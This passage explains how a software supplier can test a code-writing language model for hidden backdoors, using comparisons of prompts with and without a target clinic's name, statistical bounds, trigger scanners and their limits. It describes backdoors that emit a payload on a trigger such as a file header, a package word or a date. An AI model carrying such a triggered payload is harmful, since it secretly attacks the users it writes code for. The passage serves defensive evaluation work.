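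The supplier can then test the model in the setting where it will run, as CrowdStrike advises, and compare the code it writes with and without the clinic's name. If the backdoor succeeds 90% of the time, ten requests with the clinic's real file header would almost certainly produce the payload at least once.

This comparison works well for strong effects, but detecting small ones takes many more requests. CrowdStrike measured an increase from 19% to 27% for the Tibet prompt. With 100 requests in each group, the supplier could not reliably distinguish an increase of that size from chance.

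Prompt tests can also put an upper limit on how often a payload appears in normal use. If 3,000 typical requests produce no payload, the supplier can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. This holds only for requests like those in the test and for payloads that the supplier can recognise.

With access to the weights, the supplier can run a trigger scanner. Suppose one in 100 similar models has a backdoor, and the scanner finds 88% of them and never flags a clean model. A pass would then lower the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. If half of the backdoors have no fixed phrase, and the scanner misses those but finds 88% of the rest, a pass lowers the chance only to about 0.56%. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the supplier can't calculate its own risk this way. The supplier could not scan a hosted model, because the provider keeps the weights.

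Neither tests nor a publisher's signature can show that a model has no backdoor. The trigger might be a word in a package that the supplier has not yet installed, or a date that its testers did not think to try. A good result also applies only to the weights, adapter and harness that were tested, so the supplier has to test again if it changes any of them.
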